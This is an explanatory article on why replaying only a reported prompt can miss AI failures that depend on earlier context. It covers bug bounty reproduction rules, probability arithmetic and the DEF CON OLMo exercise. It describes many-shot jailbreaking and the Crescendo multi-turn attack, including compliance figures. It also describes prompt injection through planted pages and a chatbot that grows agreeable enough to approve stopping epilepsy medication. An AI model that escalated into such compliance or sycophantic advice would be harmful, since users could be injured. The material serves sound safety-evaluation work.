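# Does replaying a single prompt miss AI failures that depend on earlier context?

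## What a replay test measures

A replay test is an attempt to make an AI system repeat a reported failure. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (systems in which a language model acts through software tools as well as answering) get such reports from users, security researchers and their own staff. A reviewer usually tries to reproduce the behaviour before accepting a report, as software engineers do with ordinary bugs. But a language model's reply depends on everything it has just read and partly on chance, so the result of the test depends on how much of the original situation the reviewer restores and how many times they try.

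Suppose a woman with epilepsy talks to a chatbot about the side effects of her medicine for forty turns, each made up of one message from her and the chatbot's reply. Early on, the chatbot tells her to speak to her neurologist before changing anything. She keeps mentioning how tired she is, and the replies gradually become more agreeable. In the fortieth turn, she writes "So I can just stop tonight?" and the chatbot answers that she can. She reports the answer. A reviewer pastes only that question into a new session, and the chatbot asks what the user would like to stop. The reviewer tries a few more times, gets the same response, and closes the report as not reproducible.

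That conversation is invented, but the companies know the pattern. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

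Earlier messages can also change whether the same reply counts as a failure. If a user mentions in the third turn that she takes a blood thinner and asks in the fortieth which painkiller to buy, "ibuprofen" is a dangerous answer for her, though an ordinary one for most people. A reviewer who pastes in only the question might get the identical reply and see nothing wrong with it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) likewise says that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress, and that those signs may be in a separate, earlier chat.

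### What the model reads, and what it does not

A language model does not retain a conversation between replies. For each reply, the surrounding software sends it text to continue. That text is the model's context, and it includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), earlier turns, retrieved memory, tool results and the last message. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", so a conversation exists only because the developer's program sends the earlier messages again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* also instructs developers to send the full history every time. In the epilepsy example, the model read thirty-nine earlier turns along with those six words.

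Both companies can also store the history on their own servers, so that the developer's program sends only the new message. The model still reads the same text, and OpenAI still charges for every earlier token (the word fragments in which models process text) each time the conversation continues. But a developer who relied on the server's copy may have no history left to attach when a reviewer wants to replay a failure. Anthropic's version, which is in beta, deletes a conversation five minutes after its last request. OpenAI keeps individual responses for thirty days by default, with no such limit on those saved in its longer-lived conversation objects.

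Part of the context is also hidden from the person who reports the failure, so even a full copy of the visible chat can omit some of the model's input. Users rarely see the system prompt. By default, OpenAI returns its models' reasoning (the text a model generates while working towards an answer) in encrypted form. The developer's program passes it back, still encrypted, on the next call, and some models then use the reasoning from all earlier turns. ChatGPT may also add relevant information from past conversations to a new one, according to OpenAI's help page on memory.

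The same features mean that a new session does not always start blank. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that even a temporary chat can draw on existing memories, custom instructions and plugins unless the user picks the unpersonalised option before the first message. A reviewer replaying a prompt from a personal account could leave out the reporter's history and add some of the reviewer's own.

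The problem is larger for agents, because much of what determines their behaviour never enters the context. A coding agent told to empty a temporary folder might destroy somebody's work, depending on what the folder holds and perhaps on whether an earlier command left a link there to a folder elsewhere on the disk. Two runs could have word-for-word identical conversations up to that point even though only one of them does harm. State is a broader term than context. It covers everything besides the last message that can affect the outcome, including the context, stored memory, files and running processes.

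Engineers divide this state in slightly different ways. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the session (a running log of events), the harness (the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls) and the sandbox where the agent runs code and edits files. *Belayer* (2026), a crash-recovery system for agent training, distinguishes the files in an agent's container (its isolated software environment), the programs running there, and the state of external systems. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates the history the agent can see from the state of its environment and of its processes. Process state includes details that few people would think to put in a bug report, such as the current position in a stream of random numbers.

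A failure is stateful if it is much more likely with the original state than with the last message alone. It can still occasionally occur without that state.

### Three kinds of replay

Final-prompt replay sends only the last message to a fresh session, as the reviewer did in the epilepsy example. Full-context replay sends the last message with all the text the model originally read. Full-state replay also restores the memory, files, tools and processes before continuing. Full-context and full-state replay are nearly the same for a chatbot with no tools or memory, but they can differ greatly for an agent.

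The rewind menu in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates the difference. It lets a user return to an earlier point in a session and restore the conversation, the files, or both. Restoring only the conversation is full-context replay, because the model reads the old text but works with files that have since changed. Restoring both is closer to full-state replay, but according to Anthropic's documentation it leaves some changes in place, including changes the agent made to files through shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), and most changes made outside the session. If a shell command set up the failure, a replay after restoring both will probably miss it.

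Full-context replay can also miss failures in long sessions. A model can read only so much at once, so agent software often replaces a long context with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and the model then reads the summary instead. Anthropic distinguishes the session log from the model's context and says that discarding context is an irreversible decision that can cause failures. A reviewer who pastes in the complete log of a compacted session gives the model more than it originally had. If the failure happened because the summary left out an instruction, the complete log restores that instruction and the failure disappears.

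A reviewer also cannot always rebuild state by running the earlier steps again. Re-executing a trajectory (the ordered record of an agent's or conversation's messages, tool calls and results) can do real damage if it contains a payment or a deletion. *Belayer* therefore restores a saved checkpoint of the files and processes together with the context from the same moment. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) give three reasons why a re-run rarely follows the original path: model outputs vary even at the least random setting, tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter how many times each step runs. Their tool can reproduce a run exactly by returning the recorded output at every step, which is useful for testing the software around the model. However, it doesn't call the model again, so it cannot show how likely the model is to repeat the failure.

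Replay fidelity measures how closely a replayed run matches the original. It can fall short even when a researcher re-executes recorded code unchanged. When Liu and Lu (2026) did this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, 42 of 71 recorded agent failures passed their strictest checks. That rose to 68 when they reset the random-number generator before each step. How much fidelity a reviewer needs depends on the purpose. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish exact replay, in which the continuation is identical bit for bit, from replay that is equal in distribution, in which each possible continuation is as likely as before. The second is enough to confirm a report, because the chatbot only has to give bad advice about as often as it would have in the original conversation, not repeat it in the same words.

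### A single turn can hold a whole conversation

Many safety tests are "single-turn", meaning they consist of one user message and one reply. Some of these are final-prompt tests, but a single-turn test can also include earlier context. The woman in the example could paste her entire conversation into one message, label who wrote what, and ask the model to answer the last line. That single-turn test would contain nearly all of the original text. Length is seldom an obstacle, since even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accepts 128,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel.

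A developer can do this more neatly by sending a long invented dialogue in one call, in the normal conversational format, and getting a reply to its final message. Anthropic notes that the earlier assistant messages in a request need not have come from Claude. Attackers and researchers both use invented dialogues. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, fills one prompt with many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

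A single-turn test can include the earlier conversation by pasting it into the prompt, but a reviewer who sends only the final message leaves it out. A reporting form that asks for one prompt can therefore capture the history, provided the reporter knows to include it and the form accepts the length. A pasted transcript may still differ from the original conversation, because the model receives its own earlier replies as part of the user's message. Only an experiment can show whether that difference matters for a given failure.

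### The chance that a replay fails

For a given genuine failure, p is the chance that the model fails again when a reviewer restores the original state, and q is the chance that it fails when given only the last message. q is much smaller than p if the failure is stateful, and about equal to p if the failure needs no state.

Suppose a full-state replay fails with probability p and a final-prompt replay fails with probability q. If replays are independent, the probability that none of n full-state replays fails is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For n final-prompt replays, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

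These chances are usually neither 0 nor 1, even when the input is fixed. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got mixed verdicts, with some replies refusing and others complying in part or in full. Between 5% and 12% changed verdict even at temperature zero, though the automated judge's inconsistency accounts for some of that. In one of Larsen's examples, a request for a copyrighted passage, the model complied fully in 3 of 20 tries. If the true chance is 15%, a reviewer who tries that request once will most likely miss the full compliance, but has an 80% chance of seeing it at least once in ten tries.

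*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) uses the same probability model, treating each reply as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. In the calibration runs, a small Google model failed in about 5.5% of replies at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. A prompt with a 5.5% failure rate produces no failures in three tries 84% of the time. In the main experiment, which covered four models, the estimated failure rate for most prompts settled only after twenty to fifty samples.

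Both studies repeat a fixed, isolated request, and Broadwater assumes that memory has no effect. They are good evidence that chance matters, but they don't measure how much the conversation history matters. Broadwater's method would estimate q more and more precisely if applied to the last message of a long conversation, but q is the wrong number if the failure happened with chance p. The same caution applies to the attack success rate, which most safety tests publish and which is the share of adversarial test attempts that obtain the prohibited behaviour. It averages over many prompts under one set of conditions, so it doesn't show how the chance of one particular failure differs between two sets of conditions, as p and q do.

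A reviewer also needs a confirmation rule, which sets the number or share of replays that must fail before the reviewer accepts the report. The reviewer may still reject a real failure because the replay left out state (state loss), or because the model's output varies by chance and too few replays failed (sampling loss). OpenAI faced both problems when it replayed internal tasks on which a long-running model had misbehaved, to see whether new safeguards would catch the misbehavior. OpenAI notes in a footnote to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model would not necessarily misbehave again, because of "randomness and imperfection in reconstructing the environment". The first of these causes sampling loss and the second causes state loss.

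### A hundred genuine failures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company receives reports of 100 genuine failures. Of these, 60 don't depend on state and recur with probability 0.8 under either kind of replay. The other 40 do depend on state, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.02.

If each failure is replayed once, final-prompt replay confirms an expected 48.8 failures, of which 60 × 0.8 = 48 need no state and 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 are stateful. Full-state replay confirms an expected 68, of which 48 need no state and 20 are stateful.

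If the reviewer runs ten replays and accepts a report when any of them reproduces the failure, both methods are practically certain to confirm the sixty failures that don't depend on earlier context. Each stateful failure has an 18.3% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of being confirmed under final-prompt replay and a 99.9% chance under full-state replay. The expected totals are 67.3 confirmed failures with final-prompt replay and nearly 100 with full-state replay.

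Finally, suppose at least five of the ten replays must fail. A failure that has a 0.8 chance of recurring on each replay meets this threshold 99.4% of the time. One with a 0.5 chance meets it 62.3% of the time, and one with a 0.02 chance meets it less than once in a million times. The totals are 59.6 and 84.5.

The table divides the missed failures by cause. Sampling loss is what full-state replay misses under the same rule, and state loss is the further drop in failures caught when the reviewer switches to final-prompt replay.

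| Confirmation rule | Confirmed by final-prompt replay | Confirmed by full-state replay | State loss | Sampling loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One replay, which must fail | 48.8 | 68.0 | 19.2 | 32.0 |
| Any of ten must fail | 67.3 | about 100 | 32.6 | under 0.1 |
| At least five of ten must fail | 59.6 | 84.5 | 24.9 | 15.5 |

A single final-prompt replay misses more failures because of chance (sampling loss) than because of missing history (state loss). Ten tries and a lenient rule nearly eliminate the sampling loss, but final-prompt replay still misses about a third of the failures, practically all of them stateful. The state loss grows from 19.2 to 32.6 because repetition helps full-state replay find the remaining stateful failures much faster than it helps final-prompt replay.

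The loss could be systematic in this sense. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a ...". JCGM defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably, and this component averages out over enough repetitions. A slightly more practical definition works better for replay tests: an error is systematic if it runs in one direction and no practical number of replays removes it.

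The word "practical" is needed because, as long as q is above zero, enough replays will eventually produce the failure. With q = 0.02, a reviewer needs 35 final-prompt replays for a 50% chance of seeing it at least once and 149 for a 95% chance. Full-state replay with p = 0.5 needs only five for a 95% chance. If q is one in a thousand, a 95% chance requires nearly 3,000 final-prompt replays, which no reviewer will run for one report. In the epilepsy example, q is effectively zero because the pasted message never mentions medicine.

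Replaying a prompt without its history can overstate or understate how often a model fails, because history can make the model more careful or less. For example, OpenAI's 2026 changes to ChatGPT train it to use earlier signs of danger as grounds for refusing a later request, so a reviewer who strips out those signs might see the model fail more often. However, reports are a skewed sample. Each one exists because the model failed with its original state in place, which favours failures where p, the probability of failure in that state, is high. Measurements are still needed to show whether p exceeds q, the probability of failure on replay, across real reports, and by how much.

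### What a strict rule costs

The five-of-ten rule still rejects 15.5 of every 100 genuine failures when everything is restored (bottom row of the table), so missing history does not cause this loss. About 15 of the rejected failures are stateful ones that recur half the time. OpenAI (2026) applies a similar threshold to one category of report, in which text from an attacker hijacks a user's agent, and requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

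Running more replays does not help catch these cases if the required share of failures stays the same. Suppose 50 of 100 replays must fail instead of five of ten. A failure with p = 0.5 now meets the threshold 54% of the time, down from 62%. One with p = 0.4 drops from 37% to 3%. As the number of replays grows, the test measures more exactly whether the failure rate is above one half, so a model that gives dangerous advice in 40% of replays falls below the threshold. By the definition above, this part of the sampling loss is also systematic. Lowering the threshold would fix it, but restoring more state would not.

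Requiring a certain share of replays to fail works even worse for final-prompt replay. With q = 0.02, more replays make it more certain that fewer than half will fail, so the reviewer confidently rejects a real failure.

A strict rule is still useful for screening out false reports. All hundred reports in the example are genuine, but companies also receive mistaken and fabricated ones. If a model fails on some prompt 2% of the time for reasons unrelated to the report, an any-of-ten rule will "confirm" an invented story about that prompt 18% of the time, while the five-of-ten rule will almost never do so. A company that receives many poor reports has to weigh these false confirmations against the genuine failures it rejects. But if it replays only the final prompt, a strict rule will also reject almost all genuine stateful failures.

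The size of the state loss in practice depends on two numbers that the example assumed: how many failures are stateful, and q, the rate at which they recur on the last message alone. The loss is proportional to the number of stateful failures. Under the any-of-ten rule, replay loses 32.6 confirmations if forty failures in a hundred are stateful, and about four if five are. If the forty stateful failures recurred 20% of the time on the last message alone, ten replays would find most of them, and the loss would again be about four. A reviewer could then get by with replaying the last message repeatedly. The arithmetic therefore shows that final-prompt replay can miss a large part of the genuine failures, but not that it does so in practice. Establishing that would take experiments and records of actual incidents to measure what share of reported failures are stateful and how rarely those failures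 appear once the state is gone.

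## What bug bounties and reporting forms require

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their products. They publish rules on which flaws qualify and what a report has to show. A requirement that reviewers use final-prompt replay would probably appear in those rules, but no programme appears to have published one. Most programmes ask for a reproducible failure but don't specify what the reviewer should restore before trying to reproduce it. OpenAI has come closest to a single-prompt rule in its private bounties for biological risks, where it has asked for one prompt that works "from a clean chat".

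### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Its 50% reproduction threshold covers third-party prompt injection, such as an attack planted in a web page that somebody else's agent will read. OpenAI doesn't specify how many times the reviewer should try, or what state the agent should start in. A reviewer probably couldn't check such a report by replaying only the final prompt, because that prompt might be "summarise this page" and the attack is in the page. The reviewer has to restore at least the planted text. OpenAI gives no guidance on restoring earlier context, such as a note that the agent saved to its memory a week before.

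For other harmful actions by agents, OpenAI sets no reproduction threshold but wants evidence of plausible and material harm. Jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) are out of scope, as are general breaches of content policy with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The epilepsy conversation would meet the first condition, but a chatbot that becomes more agreeable over forty turns may have no discrete fix, so OpenAI could reject that report without replaying anything.

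The biology bounties are separate and open only to vetted applicants. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty*, which covered ChatGPT agent, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept those terms and also required that the attempt not set off moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, cut the questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into an ongoing programme and raised the reward to $50,000. OpenAI still asks for universal jailbreaks in the July announcement but doesn't mention a clean chat.

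The clean chat is an entry condition for a contest. Entrants design their attacks to work from a fresh start, so a reviewer misses nothing by testing them that way. The condition is also reasonable, because an attack that anyone can paste into a new chat is more dangerous than one that takes an hour of preparation. But a jailbreak that needs twenty turns of build-up can't win the top prize unless the entrant packs the build-up into one prompt as an invented dialogue. The GPT-5 version also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts, without stating whether those prompts could be sent in the same conversation.

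### Other companies' rules

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme, pays for flaws in many companies' models, and it pays more for some failures that replaying only the final prompt would probably miss. Its *AI Bug Bounty* page lists $500 for unsafe output in a single turn and $2,500 for multi-turn attacks. A chain of prompt injections with real consequences can earn $5,000. The page uses the phrase "reproducible against a stock model" for the single-turn tier, where there is little history to lose. 0DIN's *Program Scope* also covers applications that an attacker can trick into disclosing stored memory or data from other users' sessions. A reviewer can't confirm that kind of leak without first creating some memory or another session.

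In its terms, updated in October 2026, 0DIN promises to attempt validation within two weeks and requires that a flaw affect the latest available generation of the model. The terms don't describe how the reviewer will replay the flaw. Until recently, 0DIN accepted a jailbreak that worked reliably on one prohibited subject, such as instructions for making an illegal drug. It now also requires "retargetability", which tests whether the technique generalises.

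Google announced a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, though Google encourages researchers to report them anyway. The exclusion seems to be narrower than that, because *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI reporting systems, found that three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines qualify and that Google sends only content violations elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists rogue actions and the theft of sensitive data among the qualifying flaws. It adds that the programme uses the same reward multipliers as Google's other bounties, and Google's general rules adjust rewards for the quality of the report. A clear reproduction presumably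 counts towards quality, but that affects the payment more than whether Google accepts the report.

The best guide to Anthropic's and Microsoft's policies is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Anthropic invites reports on model safety and describes jailbreaking as "multi-turn", which suggests it expects some reports to contain a conversation. Microsoft defines one category, adversarial perturbation, as inputs that produce "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Taken literally, "deterministic" would mean the failure must happen every time, a much stricter standard than OpenAI's 50%.

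Piao and colleagues found that five vendors cited a lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI issues. Meta's wording was that the issue "cannot consistently be reproduced". More vendors cited insufficient demonstrable impact (eight) or said that the supposed attack was expected behaviour (seven). Wording like Meta's can exclude stateful failures even without mentioning final prompts, because a reviewer could reproduce the same failure fairly consistently with its state restored but almost never without it.

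### What the forms collect

A reviewer can restore only the context that the reporter sent or the company kept. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. The shortest form, which OpenAI hosts with the bounty platform Bugcrowd, had 7 fields, and the longest, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. OpenAI requires only four fields to be filled in, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA requires 18 to 20.

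The reporting systems are particularly weak at collecting version details. Most collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Someone who reports a problem with "Claude" might have used any of several models, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside another company's product. The reviewer may then test a product with a different system prompt from the one that failed.

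The model may also have changed since the failure. Longpre and colleagues note that users often can't see which version of an online service they are using, and that a flaw may no longer be reproducible once the company has fixed it. If the replay doesn't reproduce the failure, a reviewer who doesn't know which version the user had can't easily tell a mistaken report from an accurate report about an older model.

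The researchers also checked whether each form asks for steps to reproduce the flaw and supporting evidence. They found that the systems differ widely in what they collect and often omit details that reviewers need. No category in their comparison is specifically for the earlier conversation, stored memory or an agent's files. A reporter might include these under reproduction steps or evidence, but would have to know that they mattered. The woman with epilepsy, for example, could truthfully enter "ask whether I can just stop tonight" under "steps to reproduce" without mentioning any earlier context.

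The researchers consulted 49 experts. The security researchers among them warned that too many compulsory fields would discourage people from reporting, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. Several developers asked for a better way to identify the session where a flaw occurred, such as an automatically generated link. That might help both sides, since a company that still had the session's records could look up the context itself, including the parts the reporter never saw.

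### The DEF CON exercise of 2024

In August 2024, the organisers of a two-day event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, invited attendees to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the judges, who came from OLMo's safety programme, paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so participants had to show that OLMo didn't behave as its documentation described. The judges used a short rubric to assess whether the flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation.

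Many participants began by submitting one prompt that had produced one harmful reply. The judges considered this weak evidence of a wider problem, because it might only reflect which prompts the participant happened to try. On the first day, they changed the rules to offer $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. At the end of the day, the judges stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks, so participants with a jailbreak had to demonstrate a more general failure to earn the $500.

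The changes frustrated one participant, a security engineer who relied heavily on jailbreaks. He had complained when the judges refused his single prompts, then collected $50 awards, and then lost access to them. After several discussions with the judges, he produced more systematic demonstrations and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the greatest body of work, bringing his total to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without both the small early payments and the stricter rule that followed. Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. In response, the judges changed the documentation to exclude that use.

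The judges rejected most submissions at the first stage of review, most often because the report demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. They had the prompt and the reply on record and doubted that the failure extended any further, which is a different complaint from missing earlier context. A participant could answer that doubt by testing more prompts. But if a chatbot went wrong in the fortieth turn because of the first thirty-nine, testing more final messages wouldn't show that the failure was systematic. The user would need many long conversations, which is far more work than most users would do for $500.

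The organisers' software recorded every prompt and reply during the event. A participant therefore couldn't run a prompt a hundred times and present three failures as typical, because the judges could see the other ninety-seven replies. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. The judges also depended less on replay, since they could see in the log what the model had done.

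The judges knew less about the system itself at first. OLMo ran with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and replies. The judges had expected the software to insert a fixed refusal whenever WildGuard flagged something. While processing the reports, they discovered that the event's set-up was more permissive and instead prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. Participants couldn't see this. If the judges had replayed the jailbreaks on a copy with the fixed refusal, some would probably have failed to reproduce, even though the participants had accurately reported what the event's system did.

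### Why reviewers insist on reproduction

Reviewers have good reasons to want more than a screenshot. If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, someone who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a screenshot of that failure looks just like one from a model that fails 80% of the time. The DEF CON log avoided this problem by including attempts that didn't produce a failure, but an ordinary bounty reviewer often has only what the reporter chose to send, so the obvious way to estimate the rate is to repeat the test. Some reporters also invent evidence. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of bounty reports on ordinary software, describes a surge of AI-generated reports that look convincing but contain fabricated evidence.

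These reports take time to disprove. McGregor and colleagues compare reviewing each of the 200 DEF CON submissions to a small peer review, and they gave a full review only to reports that passed quicker checks. Mozilla has tightened its rules for the Firefox browser for similar reasons. Its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) requires a simple, reproducible test case for any reward, to reduce the time spent on "validating theoretical concerns". That is reasonable for a browser, where a reporter can often reduce a crash to one small file, but a failure that built up over forty turns may have no test case that small.

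A fixed starting point also makes results comparable. OpenAI can rank entrants to its biology bounties because they all face the same questions from the same clean chat, and 0DIN can check whether a prompt works on several providers' models. Long conversations are harder to compare because a second model would answer the first message differently, and the user would then write a different second message.

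Finally, a company needs to reproduce a failure to know whether it has fixed it. Mozilla's *Web Bug Bounty FAQ* tells reporters that the sooner Mozilla can reproduce a bug, the sooner it can fix it. For a language model, the company also needs to know how often the failure occurred before the fix. If a model failed in half of replays before a change and in none of ten afterwards, the change very probably helped, because an unchanged model would produce ten clean replays only 0.1% of the time. If it failed in only 2% of replays before the change, ten clean replays are almost no evidence that the change helped, because an unchanged model would produce them 82% of the time.

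The last argument supports strict reproduction, but it also counts against final-prompt replay, because a model with a stateful failure will nearly always pass a final-prompt test, whether or not anyone has fixed the failure. Restoring the state gives the company a failure rate high enough to measure an improvement against. The strongest arguments for using a bare prompt are workload and comparability. Restoring a long conversation takes longer, and restoring an agent's files and tools can take much longer, so a company with thousands of reports might reasonably start with the quicker test. But it would be a mistake to close a report because that test didn't reproduce the failure.

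### No count of rejected reports

How often companies make that mistake is unknown, because none appears to have published a count of AI reports it closed as not reproducible. Piao and colleagues studied policies and had no data on what happened to reports. McGregor and colleagues give the most common reason for rejection at DEF CON but no breakdown of the 200 submissions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 biology bounties put all prompts, replies and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. 0DIN publishes a "quality ratio" for its best contributors, ranging from 58% to 75%. This is presumably the share of their submissions that passed review, but 0DIN doesn't explain why the rest did not.

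The largest relevant dataset, which isn't specific to AI, comes from Zheng and colleagues. They collected 9,942 publicly disclosed reports from HackerOne, another platform that hosts bounties for companies, and 1,400 of these were invalid. They group "unreproducible problems" with known bugs and false positives as a reason for rejection and don't count them separately. Because the dataset includes only public reports, it may not reflect how private programmes treat reports.

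Their study suggests that closing a report involves judgement as well as testing. They found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome, in 25% the reporter with the lower reputation did, and in the rest the two had equal reputations. The higher-reputation reporters may have written clearer reports, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But if reviewers do give trusted reporters the benefit of the doubt, an ordinary user reporting a failure that is hard to reproduce is at a disadvantage.

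HackerOne's scoring may also discourage reports of failures that are hard to reproduce. A reporter gains seven reputation points when a company resolves the issue and loses five when the company marks the report "not applicable", a status that covers reports with no valid reproducible issue. Someone who sees a failure once, late in a long session, and can't reproduce it has a reason not to report it, in which case the failure wouldn't appear even in a record of rejected reports.

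Many other failures are never replayed because vendors have no channel for reporting them or exclude them from scope. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel for 96 of the 264 vendors. Three policies accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them, while ten accepted harmful or insecure output and twelve excluded it. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. These exclusions may well remove more genuine failures than any replay rule does, and they apply both to failures that a single prompt can reproduce and to those that depend on earlier context.

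Reviewers may mark a report "not reproducible" because they left out the original state, because the model happened to sample a different response, because the report was false, or because the company had already fixed the failure. Even a complete count of these reports in triage records therefore wouldn't show how many real failures reviewers miss by leaving out state. A company could estimate that number by replaying a sample of closed reports both with the last message alone and with the original state restored. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

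## Experiments that keep the last message and change the history

No company has published that comparison for real reports, but researchers have run similar ones in the laboratory. They give a model the same last message after different histories and measure how often it fails. Any difference in failure rate larger than chance must then come from the history.

If m is the last message, h the original history and h′ a different one, the experiment estimates P(failure | h, m) − P(failure | h′, m). For a chatbot without tools or files, this equals p − q when h′ is empty, the gap between restoring everything and sending only the last message. Researchers often shorten, reorder or rewrite the history instead of removing it. Those experiments can show that the history affected the outcome, but not what would happen without any history.

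An easier method is to read finished transcripts and judge what caused each failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how this can mislead, using ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded agent runs that contain planted attacks. About 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent in a response from a service it had called, but about 85% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure alone isn't evidence that agents trust those responses too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success for attacks in service responses were 1.15 times those for attacks delivered through files and other local routes, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show a difference in either direction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history should continue the run from the same state with only the history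 changed.

### Two results from 2024

The best-known demonstrations date from 2024 and used models that are now old. In many-shot jailbreaking, the final question can stay the same while the number of invented exchanges before it grows. Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic reported the effect in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes their main result, which held across several models and types of request, and repeats it on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The relation is a power law, which in its simplest form is:

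L(n) = C × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of invented exchanges and L is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful reply, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability with the sign reversed. C and α are positive constants. As n grows, L falls, which means the harmful reply becomes more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.5, so that four times as many exchanges halve L. If L is 8 with 16 exchanges, it is 4 with 64 and 2 with 256. The probability of the reply, e^(−L), rises from 0.03% to 1.8% and then to 13.5%. An attack that looks useless with a few exchanges can therefore work with a few hundred. These probabilities are for one particular reply, and a model can word a harmful answer in many ways, so the overall failure rate would be higher.

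A reviewer who restored only some of the exchanges would see a failure rate between q and p. Sending only the question would discard nearly everything the model had read. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, found that an attack with 128 exchanges came to about 33,000 tokens. However, a reporter who copies the whole prompt usually keeps the exchanges.

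*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) compares the effect to fine-tuning (further training on examples), except that the model's weights don't change. It proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to the context as a defence. A reviewer who replayed a prompt without that example might find the model less safe than the product is.

Russinovich and his co-authors introduced the other 2024 attack, Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's own replies. Most of their paper reports attack success rates, but one short test isolates the effect of context. They took a three-message conversation that had already worked on LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023. Its goal was only to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They then left out earlier messages and measured how likely the model was to comply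 with a later one.

| Message measured | Earlier messages, with the model's replies | Probability of complying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | None | 36.2% |
| Second | First | 99.99% |
| Third | Second | 17.3% |
| Third | First and second | 99.9% |
| Third, reworded to be more explicit | First and second | Under 1% |

The top two rows compare final-prompt replay with full-context replay of the same message, and the history made a large difference. If compliance were the reported failure, one final-prompt replay would miss it 64% of the time. Ten replays would reproduce it at least once 99% of the time, which would be enough for a reviewer who required only one reproduction. But the failure would appear in at least five of the ten replays only 28% of the time.

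The third message refers back to the conversation, and the researchers didn't test it without any earlier messages. Their 17.3% figure is the failure rate a reviewer would see after restoring the latest exchange but not the first one. Ten such replays would have an 85% chance of reproducing the failure at least once and a 2% chance of meeting the five-of-ten rule.

The bottom row shows why it is risky to reword a message when reporting a failure. A message that refers back to earlier turns is hard to understand alone, so a reporter might rewrite it to say what it refers to. In this example, that change made the model almost certain to refuse, even with the whole history in place.

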